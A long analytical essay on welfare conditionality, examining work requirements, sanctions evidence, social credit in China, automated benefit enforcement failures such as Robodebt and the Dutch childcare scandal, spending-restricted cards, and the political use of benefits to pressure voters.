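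Eli McCreary of Omaha should probably have been in that last group. He was 64, with diabetes and lung disease, and had recently left treatment for drug addiction. Shortly after doctors found cancer in his kidney, a hospital told him he no longer had Medicaid and would have to pay for his appointments. A call-centre worker then told him he had not met the work requirement, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Nebraska Rushed Medicaid Work Rules* (2026). Nebraska Appleseed says this delayed his care by more than two months. The insurer running his Medicaid plan agreed to sort out the problem once he turned 65, the age at which Americans qualify for Medicare.

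Nebraska's health department calls the launch very successful, saying that 86% of affected applicants met the rule or qualified for an exclusion and 93% of existing members kept their cover. If 7% of all 70,000 members lost theirs, that would be about 4,900 people, far fewer than the 30,000 in an estimate that WNYC cites. But these early results come from a fairly lenient version of the rule. Existing members need only one month of qualifying activity since their last renewal, which in 2026 usually means one month in twelve. From 2027, renewals will come every six months, so members will usually have only six months to complete that month of activity, and they will have twice as many chances to miss a letter.

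New applicants face a harder test because they must show activity in the month before they apply. A woman who loses her job in March, lives on savings through April and applies in May could fail unless she has an exemption or did something else that counts. The programme is supposed to help people when their income stops, so this would be a serious flaw during a wave of layoffs.

On 13 November 2026 CMS let states delay enforcing the Medicaid work requirement. Until the end of June 2027, they may check whether people meet it without refusing or removing anyone for failing it. States have until 11 December to decide. Casolo (2026), in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, named Connecticut and California among the first to say they would delay. By 24 November about a dozen states had said so, while Iowa planned to go ahead on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Medicaid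 recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to repeal the requirement, but Trump could veto a repeal.

The same law extended the food-stamp work rule to people aged 55 to 64 and to people whose youngest child is 14 to 17. ABC News reports that the number of people on food stamps fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, from 41.7 million to 35.9 million, faster than official forecasters expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, and officials there blamed the state's difficulties in applying the new requirements. These totals have no comparison group, so they don't establish how much of the fall the work rule caused.

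### Older experiments with better results

The best evidence in favour of work requirements comes from the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, when several states randomly assigned people on cash welfare, most of them single mothers, to mandatory welfare-to-work programmes. The best known programme was in Riverside County, California, where staff pressed people to take almost any job quickly, helped them search and cut the benefits of those who refused to take part. Over three years, participants earned 49% more than a control group. This result is the main reason many economists of that generation took work requirements seriously.

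A larger federal evaluation then followed eleven such programmes for five years. Most raised employment and earnings, but the gains usually shrank over time, and people's total income barely changed because they lost about as much in benefits as they gained in wages. Gray and colleagues report that, in later research on cash welfare, requirements raised employment and moved people off benefits but lowered total income, because many households left welfare without a job.

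These programmes did better than the food-stamp rule in Virginia partly because they usually combined the work requirement with job-search classes, help with childcare and a member of staff who knew the claimant. The experiments tested the whole package, so they cannot show what the threat of a penalty achieved without the help. Timing also mattered. American employers were hiring heavily in the later 1990s, and job-search theory predicts that pressure on claimants has the most effect when jobs are plentiful.

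An experiment in Kentucky comes closer to isolating the effect of the threat. In the mid-1990s the state randomly assigned some people on unemployment insurance to compulsory job-search services. Dan Black, Jeffrey Smith and colleagues found that those selected claimed benefits for about two weeks less and earned more over the following year. Many stopped claiming soon after a letter told them they had been selected, before attending any services. Both theories can explain this, since the letter may have made people look harder for work, or it may have exposed people who had a job lined up and were in no hurry to start. But everyone in the study had worked recently enough to qualify for insurance, and for them a job was a realistic alternative to attending a class.

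### After a sanction

The review of sanctions research by Pattaro and colleagues found a similar mix of short-term gains and later harms. Most labour market studies reported that sanctions moved people into jobs faster, but the jobs tended to be worse and less stable, and sanctions led more people to leave the labour force altogether. Studies of wider effects linked sanctions to material hardship, poor health and, in some cases, child maltreatment. These links are less certain because most of the studies were not experimental, and people already in trouble are more likely to miss an appointment and be penalised for it.

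Patrick Arni, Rafael Lalive and Jan van Ours used official Swiss records to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of a benefit cut. Both led unemployed people to find jobs sooner, but also made them more likely to stop looking for work. Both lowered later earnings, and a cut also shortened the time people kept the job they found. Overall, sanctioned people had less income after unemployment. A ministry that counts only how quickly people leave benefits would miss this loss and record the policy as a success. Job-search theory predicts most of these effects, including the lower pay.

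A British government study was even less favourable to sanctions. It covered people on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and the Department for Work and Pensions published it in 2023 after resisting its release. On average, sanctioned claimants took longer to move into paid work and earned less once they did. Sanctioned and unsanctioned claimants also differed in other ways, so some of the gap may reflect problems that the records did not capture. Nor did the study measure whether the threat of a sanction alone pushed claimants into work. But a harmful effect is plausible because Britain has no lower tier of benefit, and people who cannot afford a phone or a bus fare will find it harder to look for work.

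British sanctions are mostly for minor failures. In 2024, about nine in ten sanctions on Universal Credit claimants followed a missed appointment, and very few followed a refusal to take a job. Some people who miss appointments are avoiding work, but others are ill, confused or looking after somebody.

### When governments eased the rules

Evidence from Finland suggests that sanctions are not the main thing keeping claimants in the labour market, since employment did not fall when the requirement to look for work was removed. In 2017 Finland began giving 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month for two years without that requirement. In the first year they worked about as much as the comparison group. In the second they worked about six days more, but by then the government had tightened the rules for everyone else, so the two groups differed in more ways than planned. Participants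 could also keep the money if they found a job, which gave them a stronger financial reason to work and may have hidden some loss of effort from dropping the requirement.

Around the same time, Dutch cities ran trials that exempted some social assistance recipients from the duty to look for work, gave others more intensive help, and let others keep more of what they earned. The exempted group found work about as often as people under the normal rules. However, the trials were small, and everyone in them had volunteered, so they may have overrepresented people who wanted a job anyway.

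In Germany, the campaign group Sanktionsfrei promised randomly selected claimants that for three years it would refund any benefits they lost to sanctions. The trial found no effect on employment. A constitutional court ruling limited sanctions nationally in 2019, and the government softened them further in a 2023 reform. Enzo Weber of the federal employment agency's Institute for Employment Research estimated in 2024 that this reform had reduced the rate at which claimants found jobs by roughly 6%. The reform changed several rules at once, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of sanctions. But it covers the whole country, and a national change can affect what people expect of each other in a way that a trial with a few hundred participants cannot.

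On this evidence, easing sanctions appears to reduce employment only slightly, if at all. A government that badly needs workers might still consider that loss too large, but in a post-labour economy there would be no such loss.

### A work test where there is no work

American rules already allow exemptions in places where employers are not hiring. Nebraska exempted residents of Dawson County from the Medicaid work requirement after a plant closed there, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. Nebraska DHHS's *Work Requirements* says the exemption lasts as long as county unemployment is above 8% or one and a half times the national rate.

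These limits suit a local slump but would work badly in a national loss of jobs, because few counties could have unemployment much above the national average. The 8% limit would help at first. However, official unemployment figures include only people who are looking for work. Once people stopped looking, measured unemployment would fall, and the work requirement could return to places where paid work had disappeared for good.

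Claimants would then have to comply by studying or volunteering, and someone would have to provide the places. A town where 10,000 adults each had to complete 80 hours a month would need 800,000 hours of approved activity, equivalent to 5,000 full-time jobs. Some of it might be valuable, such as visiting lonely neighbours or coaching children. But charities could not take on that many people at once, and the quickest way to fill the gap would be online courses and make-work. The state would also have to verify every hour. Software could do that cheaply, but someone would still decide which activities count, and politicians in some countries have used similar control over public works to pressure voters.

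The test would still screen people, but no longer by what they could earn. In the earlier example, the person who could earn $15 an hour stayed away because the programme would have cost her $1,200 in wages. If nobody can earn a wage, *w* is zero for everyone and nobody loses earnings by taking part. People with large savings or shares might still decide that $500 was not worth 80 hours of their time, so the test would keep some of them out. Checking people's assets would also keep them out, without taking up 80 hours of everyone else's time.

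It would also keep out people who could not do the activity or could not prove they had done it. In Virginia the requirement affected homeless people most, even though the state had a functioning labour market and a list of exemptions. Marta could probably manage her 20 hours a week, since she was a bookkeeper and is used to forms. Someone with no fixed address, an undiagnosed illness or a broken phone would find it much harder, and without wage work they would have no job to turn to if they failed.

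## How do scoring and automated checks tie benefits to behaviour?

For most of the history of social security, officials checked whether claimants met a condition by reading forms and holding interviews. Governments can now compare records from courts, tax offices, employers and shops, and let software act on any mismatch. This makes existing conditions cheaper to enforce. It also makes social scoring, in which behaviour in one area of life can bring penalties in unrelated ones, far more practical than it was with paper records.

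### Social credit in China

The best-known example, China's social credit system, is a collection of separate schemes. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, describes four kinds: blacklists for serious breaches of the law, a government financial credit register, commercial credit ratings from technology companies, and local point schemes. Only 19 of about 330 cities had a point scheme, and no single national score exists for every citizen, though many people outside China believe one does. According to Mapping China's *The Social Credit System* (2019), "social credit" means a record of trustworthiness, which need not include a score, and companies and public bodies have such records too.

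The government's own language may have encouraged the mistake. Under its 2014 plan, trustworthy people would enjoy benefits in all areas of life, while untrustworthy people would face restraints and punishments. Backer (2025), commenting on newer guidelines in *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, recalls a vast and intense reaction in China and abroad that faded fairly quickly.

The courts run the blacklist that affects individuals most directly. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people and companies that ignore court judgments, typically by not paying a debt. ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025* reports that those listed cannot buy luxury travel, premium services or other expensive things until they settle what they owe. In 2016, 44 agencies agreed to help enforce the list through 55 measures against people on it. An airline's booking system, for example,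 checks a passenger's identity number against the list and refuses to sell a ticket to anyone on it, so no official has to consider the trip. Official figures for 2018, which combine several blacklists, show 17.5 million blocked attempts to buy air tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets.

A sensible argument for the travel limits is that someone who can afford to fly can probably afford to pay a creditor, and the limits end once the debt is settled. The argument is weaker for penalties that have little to do with money, such as a bar on joining the civil service.

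Much of the rest of the system concerns businesses. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German research institute MERICS, finds that the system's main purpose became enforcing existing laws and regulations. A factory that breaks safety rules, for example, gets a record that other regulators can see. In March 2025 the central authorities issued guidelines with 23 measures to bring every type of entity under unified rules. China's State Council describes the problems they address as inconsistent regulation and too little sharing of credit information. Interesse, in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, reports that firms in the worst category lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings.

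Companies have had a new procedure for getting negative entries removed since April 2026, according to the *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism* (2025) by the law firm CMS. Plans for a national framework for evaluating company credit came the same month, as Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports. For individuals, the unified rules in the 2025 guidelines would make it harder for a local official to invent an offence, but better data sharing would mean that each listing affects more of a person's life. China's planning agency, which coordinates social credit, says it also wants to prevent excessive data collection.

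### Points for good behaviour

The local schemes come closest to the popular image of social credit. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, every adult starts with 1,000 points and has a grade from AAA to D, according to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*. Residents gain points for giving blood or volunteering and lose them for traffic offences or tax evasion. The best grade brings small benefits, such as a free medical check-up and 300 yuan off the heating bill.

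Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied the 2019 rules of a similar scheme in a city of a million people, which they call Meritown. According to SCCEI, 124 of the rules rewarded conduct and 265 punished it. Two-thirds of the punishable acts were already illegal, but the rest were legal, including some petitions to the local government. Petitioning made up 67% of the political offences in the most severe category, whose offences immediately lowered a person's grade.

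Points also put very different kinds of conduct on the same scale. Someone who abused a family member lost 50 points and could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. 28% of the penalties targeted rural residents, but only 6% of the opportunities for rewards did. Officials could also change the rules quickly. During the pandemic, they took away 10 points for not wearing a mask and gave 100 for helping with disease control.

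China's social credit system has also been extended to income support, at least on paper. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began grading its residents in 2010, and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University reports that those with low grades faced extra scrutiny when they applied for welfare. Chinese state media compared the scheme to the "good citizen" certificates of the wartime Japanese occupation. In a 2016 directive, the central authorities told agencies to restrict court defaulters' access to government subsidies and social security funds. It is unclear how often officials did this to people with nothing else to live on. In 2019 China's planning agency said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them.

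The evidence that social credit improves behaviour is thin. Officials say that 3.51 million people and companies had paid debts, taxes or fines by the end of 2018 after being blacklisted, but some would have paid anyway. A press report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) quotes a Rongcheng entrepreneur as saying that drivers had started stopping at pedestrian crossings for fear of losing points. Yet the South China Morning Post found that few people on the city's streets had heard of their score.

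In a 2018 online survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80% approved of social credit and about 1% disapproved. Some respondents may have been cautious about criticising the government, and many knew only the commercial schemes, which offer perks such as deposit-free bicycle hire. In a later experiment, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told some Chinese students that the authorities could use social credit for repression, and those students' support fell. Telling students that social credit helped maintain social order did not raise support.

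### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The European Union has banned some forms of social scoring, but democracies also link official records to benefits, usually to find fraud or overpayments. One of the worst failures was in the Netherlands, where the tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents had been entitled to it. Parents had to prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare bill. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so if a couple had received €10,000 and could not account for the last €500 of their share, it could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

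From 2013 a self-learning risk model helped officials decide whose claims to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that staff who reviewed a high-scoring claim could not see the reason for the score. When officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they might also stop the benefits of all its customers.

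Software was therefore only one cause. Even if the selection of cases had been perfectly fair, the penalty would have ruined families who had made small mistakes, because it bore no relation to the size of the mistake. Officials then labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan.

The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The Australian politician Bill Shorten called the affair a "Robodebt-style scam" and contrasted the resignation with Australia, where no minister had lost a job over a similar scandal (Shorten, 2021).

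### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a system known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with what the person had reported while on benefit. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that it was wrong or face a demand for repayment.

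A student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The system would have assumed that she earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. If earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced her benefit by A$400, the department would have claimed that she owed A$5,200 (13 × A$400), when she owed nothing. Her case would have been typical. Austaxpolicy points out that most unemployed people and students on benefit received it for only part of the year, and that almost nobody's income was completely stable.

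Averaging predated the automated system. Officials had matched tax and benefit records since 1991, but they first asked for payslips and then usually wrote to the employer, and their guidelines allowed averaging only when everything else had failed. These checks limited them to about 20,000 investigations a year. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, report that the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week, which was possible because the department now left recipients to find their old payslips. Some had to go back six years. Nobody had warned them to keep the records, and many never saw the letter because they had moved house.

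Automation can turn an eligibility rule into a demanding behavioural condition without any change in the law. Robodebt enforced an income test, an eligibility rule that formally set no conditions on behaviour. In practice, people were safe from a false debt only if they had kept years of paperwork and answered every letter.

The evidence in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021) showed that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. These totals don't show how many people had been overpaid, because averaging cannot establish that. Some victims went without food, and some killed themselves. The government eventually cancelled the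 debts and refunded the money. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Oversight failed for years. In a 2017 investigation for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, Meers and colleagues still considered the debts accurate on the information available. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The system ended only in September 2019, when the government's own Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

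### Demerit points for Australian jobseekers

Since 2018 Australia has also used an automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, to enforce conditions on unemployment benefits. Recipients must look for jobs, attend appointments and do other tasks, most of them set by private companies with government contracts. They get a demerit if they miss a task without a valid reason. After five demerits and an official assessment, they can enter the "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. After a third, their benefit is cancelled, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

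Until 2022, the law said that officials "must" cut or cancel the payment of anyone in the penalty zone who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed this to "may", which required officials to consider whether the penalty suited the case, but nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that once an official recorded a failure without an excuse, the system cancelled the payment immediately. Officials still spoke to the jobseeker and decided whether there was a reasonable excuse, but this was no protection against an unsuitable penalty because the software gave them no chance to decide whether to apply it.

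The government found 964 people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of those using the employment service. Other parts of the framework may have affected far more people. The advocacy group Economic Justice Australia estimates that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024 (The Point, 2026). The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the software in 2025 and concluded that it could not vouch for the system's decisions. Deloitte had to reissue its *Statement of Assurance* (2025) to correct faulty citations.

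The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined the decisions that came before a cancellation. Officials had investigated 18,170 failures that the private companies reported in the penalty zone, and had rejected 27% of them after talking to the jobseeker, most often because the person had been ill or confused about what they had to do. A reported failure in the penalty zone suspended the payment at once, so each of those roughly 4,900 rejected reports could have stopped someone's money before anyone heard their explanation. The Ombudsman suggested giving people five days to respond before their payment is suspended.

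At an earlier stage, in three months of 2024, officials assessed 3,820 people who had collected enough demerits to face the penalty zone and found that 51% were not capable of meeting the requirements. About 60% of those cases were decided on information that the jobseeker had only just disclosed. The Ombudsman observed that the result depended heavily on how well people could speak up for themselves to an official they had never met.

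The Ombudsman also wrote that most of Australia's 652,300 jobseekers were unlikely to find lasting work however hard they tried, because unemployment was already about as low as it could go without raising inflation. That would be true in a post-labour economy, but it goes too far for the current one. A floor under the unemployment rate limits how many people can have jobs at one time, but individuals still move in and out of work.

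The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused most of the penalties while it tried to make the system lawful. Temporary suspensions continued, and data cited by the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, show that employment companies issued 618,000 suspension notices between July and September 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter. On 26 October 2026, DEWR brought back two of the paused penalties. One cancels the payments of people who are told to get back in touch and don't do so within four weeks, and the other suspends payments for refusing work. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) says that the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in the year before the pause. Duggan, who heads the department, expects the remaining penalties to return in early 2027, with officials making the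 decisions where the law requires it (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

### Cards that limit spending

Governments can also restrict what people buy with their benefits. In several regions of Australia between 2016 and 2023, 80% of a recipient's benefits went onto the Cashless Debit Card, which did not work for alcohol, gambling or cash withdrawals. The first site was Ceduna in South Australia, where most participants were Indigenous.

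The evaluations did not show whether the card worked. In a 2017 study by the research firm ORIMA, 41% of participants who drank said they were drinking less, but 32% of all participants thought the card had made their lives worse and only 23% thought it had made them better. People may tell an interviewer what the government wants to hear, and the Auditor-General found in 2018 that the monitoring was too weak to establish whether social harm had fallen. A University of Adelaide evaluation in 2021 also recorded reports of less drinking but could not separate the card's effect from that of other alcohol measures. Participants described feeling ashamed at the till and having trouble buying second-hand goods. A new government abolished the card, though compulsory limits on spending continued in the Northern Territory.

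An earlier scheme there, meant to make parents spend more on food and less on alcohol, offers better evidence because it reached Aboriginal communities at different times. Mary-Alice Doyle, Stefanie Schurer and Sven Silburn compared babies born before and after it arrived and found that it reduced average birth weight by about 85 grams. They suggest that disruption to family finances could be responsible.

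American food stamps have always had limits, and they don't cover alcohol, tobacco, medicine or most hot meals. By the end of 2025 the federal government had also let 18 states exclude products such as sugary drinks or sweets, and the first of these bans began in January 2026. In a Minnesota trial published in 2016, Lisa Harnack and colleagues gave 279 adults on low incomes food benefits under different sets of rules. Diets improved most when a ban on sugary foods was combined with a bonus for buying fruit and vegetables, and less with the ban alone.

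Such limits are fairly easy to get around while people have other money. A family with $300 in food stamps and $1,200 in wages can buy lemonade with the wages. A ban changes what the family buys only if they want to spend more on banned goods than they have in cash. Marta, whose whole income is on a card in the third scheme, would have no cash, so every ban would take full effect. Evidence from people with some cash therefore understates how much control a spending card would give the payer after wages had disappeared.

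Programmable money is digital currency with built-in rules about who can spend it, on what and by when. Small versions exist. In October 2020 the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each in the central bank's digital currency, and took back whatever they had not spent at approved shops within a week. In 2021 India introduced digital vouchers that a recipient can use only for a specified purpose, such as a vaccination. No country yet pays all its benefits in programmable money. The European Central Bank has said that a digital euro, if it issues one, will never be programmable money.

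A payer could do most of this without programmable money, since ordinary cards can already refuse a purchase by type of shop or product. German states have given asylum seekers payment cards that typically limit cash withdrawals to €50 a month. Programmable money could add control after the first transaction. A shopkeeper who received Marta's money might be unable to give her cash for it, and an expiry date would prevent her from building up savings.

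### What changes when checking is cheap

When each check took up an official's time, a government could not afford to enforce every rule it wrote. A check saves the payer money on average if *p* × *s* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the share of people in breach, *s* is the amount saved for each breach found, and *k* is the cost of a check. If 2% of recipients break a rule and each breach found saves $500, a check is worth $10 on average. If an official costs $40 an hour and needs an hour per case, the payer loses an average of $30 per check. Software that costs five cents per case would be worth running even if only one person in 9,000 were in breach. Hundreds of minor rules that used to go unenforced could then be enforced.

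The calculation leaves out the harm caused by mistakes, most of which falls on recipients. Suppose a country pays 10 million people and 2% of them, or 200,000, are breaking a rule. An automated check that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people would correctly flag 180,000 people and wrongly flag 98,000 of the other 9.8 million. About 35% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

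| Share in breach | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Innocent share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 180,000 | 98,000 | 35% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 18,000 | 99,800 | 85% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 180,000 | 9,800 | 5% |

In the second row, people follow the rules better. Breaches become rare but the number of wrong flags barely changes, so an official who assumes that a flagged person broke the rules will usually be wrong.

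Repeated checks add to the problem. If a monthly check wrongly flags 1% of innocent people at random, each has an 11% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Over forty years of payments the chance is above 99%, with about five wrong flags on average. Real errors would instead keep hitting people with irregular hours, several addresses or a name that two databases spell differently, so many recipients would never be wrongly flagged and some would be flagged constantly.

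Human review can remove most of the wrong flags, but it brings back some of the cost that automation saved. Spending an hour on each of the 278,000 cases would take about 170 full-time staff for a year, or about 2,000 if the check ran monthly. A government could afford that in a rich automated economy. AI could also do some of the reviewing, though a second system that relies on the same faulty records would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If payments continue during the review, Marta loses an afternoon explaining a wrong flag, but if they stop and she has no wage or savings, she may be unable to pay the rent before anyone reads her explanation.

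### Automation that finds people to pay

The same technology can also help recipients. Meers and colleagues argue that automated systems can make decisions more accurate and consistent if they are well managed and used in the right areas. A computer applies the same rule to everyone, while an official may be tired or dislike the claimant. Tax records that reveal undeclared earnings can also show that someone's income has fallen and that the state owes them more. Nebraska's checks of wage data spared many people on Medicaid from having to prove that they worked.

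Some governments have paid benefits with few or no forms. In the second half of 2021, the United States sent monthly child payments to about 36 million families, most of whom did not have to apply because the tax service already had their details. Parents too poor to file a tax return had to sign up separately, and some missed out. Automatic payment works best for people already in government records, which often don't include the poorest.

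During the pandemic, Togo's government had no reliable list of poor households, so researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. People received money on their phones after a short registration. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the model left out 4–21% fewer of the eligible poor than the other methods available to the government, which chose people mainly by where they lived. A full register of households would have done better than the model.

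Software could also identify people who should be exempt from conditions. Illness was one of the main reasons Australian officials rejected penalties, and a link to hospital records might have stopped some of those penalties from being proposed. But the link would also have given the employment department information about jobseekers' health, and no database could include what people had never told anyone, such as violence at home. A flat payment to every adult resident would avoid these problems because nobody would need an exemption.

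## Do those who control benefits use them to win obedience?

Officials who can stop a person's payment may be able to influence how she votes or whether she joins a protest. But a benefit can also affect an election without coercion. Voters may support a government because they like a programme it runs. Officials may also be lenient before an election with people who break the programme's rules, which is unfair but gives recipients something they want. Coercion begins when an official lets a recipient know that she will lose her money unless she votes, marches or keeps quiet as instructed.

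Such a threat works only if the official has discretion over who gets paid and can see something of how people vote or act, and if the recipient has few other ways to live. Roughly, the recipient will give in if *p* × *L* is greater than *v*, where *p* is the chance, as she sees it, that she will lose the payment if she disobeys, *L* is how much worse off she would then be, and *v* is what acting on her own views is worth to her.

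Discretion and monitoring raise *p*, while a lack of alternatives raises *L*. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 2% chance that skipping a government rally will cost her a month's payment of $1,500, and staying at home is worth $10 to her. If she could replace all but $100 of the payment by working, skipping the rally would cost her $2 on average, and she would stay at home. With no work available, it would cost her $30 on average, and she would probably go. Officials may never have to carry out the threat, or even state it, if enough people believe it.

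### Sparing recipients before an election

Brazil's Bolsa Família is the best-studied case of officials bending the rules of a conditional programme. It began in 2003 and grew into the world's largest conditional cash transfer, reaching about 14 million families. Each school-aged child had to attend at least 85% of school days every month, and from 2006 the central government worked much harder to enforce this. A family received only a notice after the first failure, and its payment was delayed by a month after the second. It lost two months' payments after each of the third and fourth failures, and lost the benefit entirely after the fifth.

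Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara (2017), in *The Political Economy of Program Enforcement*, used the timing of penalty notices to study how voters react to these penalties. Families collected their money, along with any penalty notice, on a date set by the last digit of an identity number, which is random. In October 2008, families with digits from 1 to 5 got their notices in the week before the second round of the mayoral elections, and the rest got theirs in the week after. So within the same city, some postcodes happened to have more families who received a penalty notice just before voting.

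In those postcodes, candidates from the coalition of President Lula, whose government ran the programme, did worse. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of recipient families warned before the vote lowered their vote share by about one percentage point. The effect was larger for notices that came with a loss of money. Notices sent in November, after the election, made no difference. Sitting mayors from outside the coalition did not lose support, so recipients apparently blamed the national government.

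Only big cities hold a second round, so these results come from 30 municipalities, and a coalition candidate was running in just 18 of them. In the first round, which covered the whole country, the coalition also did worse where more families had received warnings in July. That pattern is weaker evidence because the July comparison did not rely on random timing.

Recipients in Brazil therefore punished the politicians they held responsible for enforcing the condition, which gave those politicians a reason to enforce it less. Brollo and colleagues tested whether mayors did so, using the rule that a Brazilian mayor can serve only two terms in a row. With a regression discontinuity design, they compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won a second term, and so could not run again, with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost to a newcomer who could. Among mayors from the president's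 coalition, the share of families warned in election years was 0.6 percentage points lower, or about a fifth lower, under those who could run again. The researchers found no such gap among other mayors or in the year before an election, and the number of families on the programme did not differ either.

The leniency seems to have come from the schools. The share of recipient pupils recorded as attending less than 85% of the time was about one percentage point lower where a coalition mayor could run again, a drop equal to 27% of the average. Schools did not excuse a larger share of absences, and the ministry did not spare families whose absences it knew about. The gap was concentrated in towns where many recipients went to schools with politically appointed principals. Brollo and colleagues infer that schools misreported attendance. They had no independent count of children in classrooms,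 but a real improvement would be unlikely to appear only in election years and mainly in politically connected schools.

Brazilian officials also choose when to add people to the programme. For three months before an election, the law bars candidates from inaugurations and restricts government logos, but agencies can keep handing out benefits. Bueno, in *The Timing of Public Policies*, found that officials added more people to Bolsa Família and a public housing programme shortly before these restrictions began and fewer afterwards. Officials buying votes would have had good reason to continue until election day, so these officials apparently cared more about being seen to deliver the benefit. Bueno also checked the political connections of a million housing recipients and found little evidence of vote-buying.

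None of this amounts to officials threatening individuals, but principals who can overlook absences can also choose not to. Brollo and colleagues measured leniency by town, so they could not tell from their figures whether principals were more lenient with families who supported the mayor.

### Pressure under a secret ballot

In Hungary, officials used benefits to pressure individuals. After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in 2010, it restricted unemployment benefits and made most social assistance depend on taking part in public works. Local councils could add their own conditions, and mayors had wide discretion over who got a public works job. In ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary*, the political scientist Isabela Mares says this work was many people's only source of income in areas that had lost their industry.

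In *Conditionality & coercion*, Mares and Young describe how mayors and other local officials in Hungary and Romania offered benefits to people who would support their candidate and threatened others. To measure how common this was, they surveyed 1,860 people in 93 rural Hungarian communities soon after the parliamentary election of April 2014. People may be afraid to admit that an official has threatened them, so the survey used a list experiment. One group heard three harmless statements about election day and said how many were true. The other group heard the same statements plus a sensitive one, for example that the respondent had worried a relative would lose a public works job if she voted the wrong way. Nobody had to say which statements were true. If the first group averaged 1.05 true statements and the second 1.11, about 6% of people must have had that worry.

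The estimates were between 5% and 7% for each of four practices: pressure over public works jobs, pressure from moneylenders, gifts in return for votes, and favours from the mayor's staff. The researchers chose three counties where they expected to find such practices, so these figures do not describe Hungary as a whole. The question about public works also measured worry, which people can feel even if no one has threatened them. People with welfare, a public works job or credit were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to report pressure over public works.

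Officials could pressure voters even though 96% of those surveyed believed their ballot was secret. They could still see who turned up to vote, and they often knew which party people preferred. So the people who reported pressure tended to be strong party supporters, especially those who shared the mayor's party. Such supporters were also more likely to have received credit or a public works job. Loyalty seems to have helped them get a benefit, which officials could then threaten to take away if they didn't vote. These are correlations from a noisy method, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

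An official can also make people doubt that the ballot is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that this doubt is one reason vote-buying survives. They used a survey experiment in Mexico to study how a candidate's gifts affect voters' confidence in the secret ballot. If a candidate offers to pay for a vote, the voter may suspect that the candidate can check it.

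Evidence from Romania and Bulgaria suggests that threats work best on people with few alternatives. *Economic intimidation in contemporary elections* (Mares and Muntean, 2018) found that workplace intimidation at election time was most widespread where a few large employers dominated the local economy, and became less important as that economy grew more varied. The study concerns wages rather than benefits, but depending on one possible employer is much like depending on one possible source of benefits. *Pressure, Favours, and Vote-buying* (Mares, Muntean and Petrova, 2017) also found that the political use of state resources in the two countries varied with how often local power changed hands.

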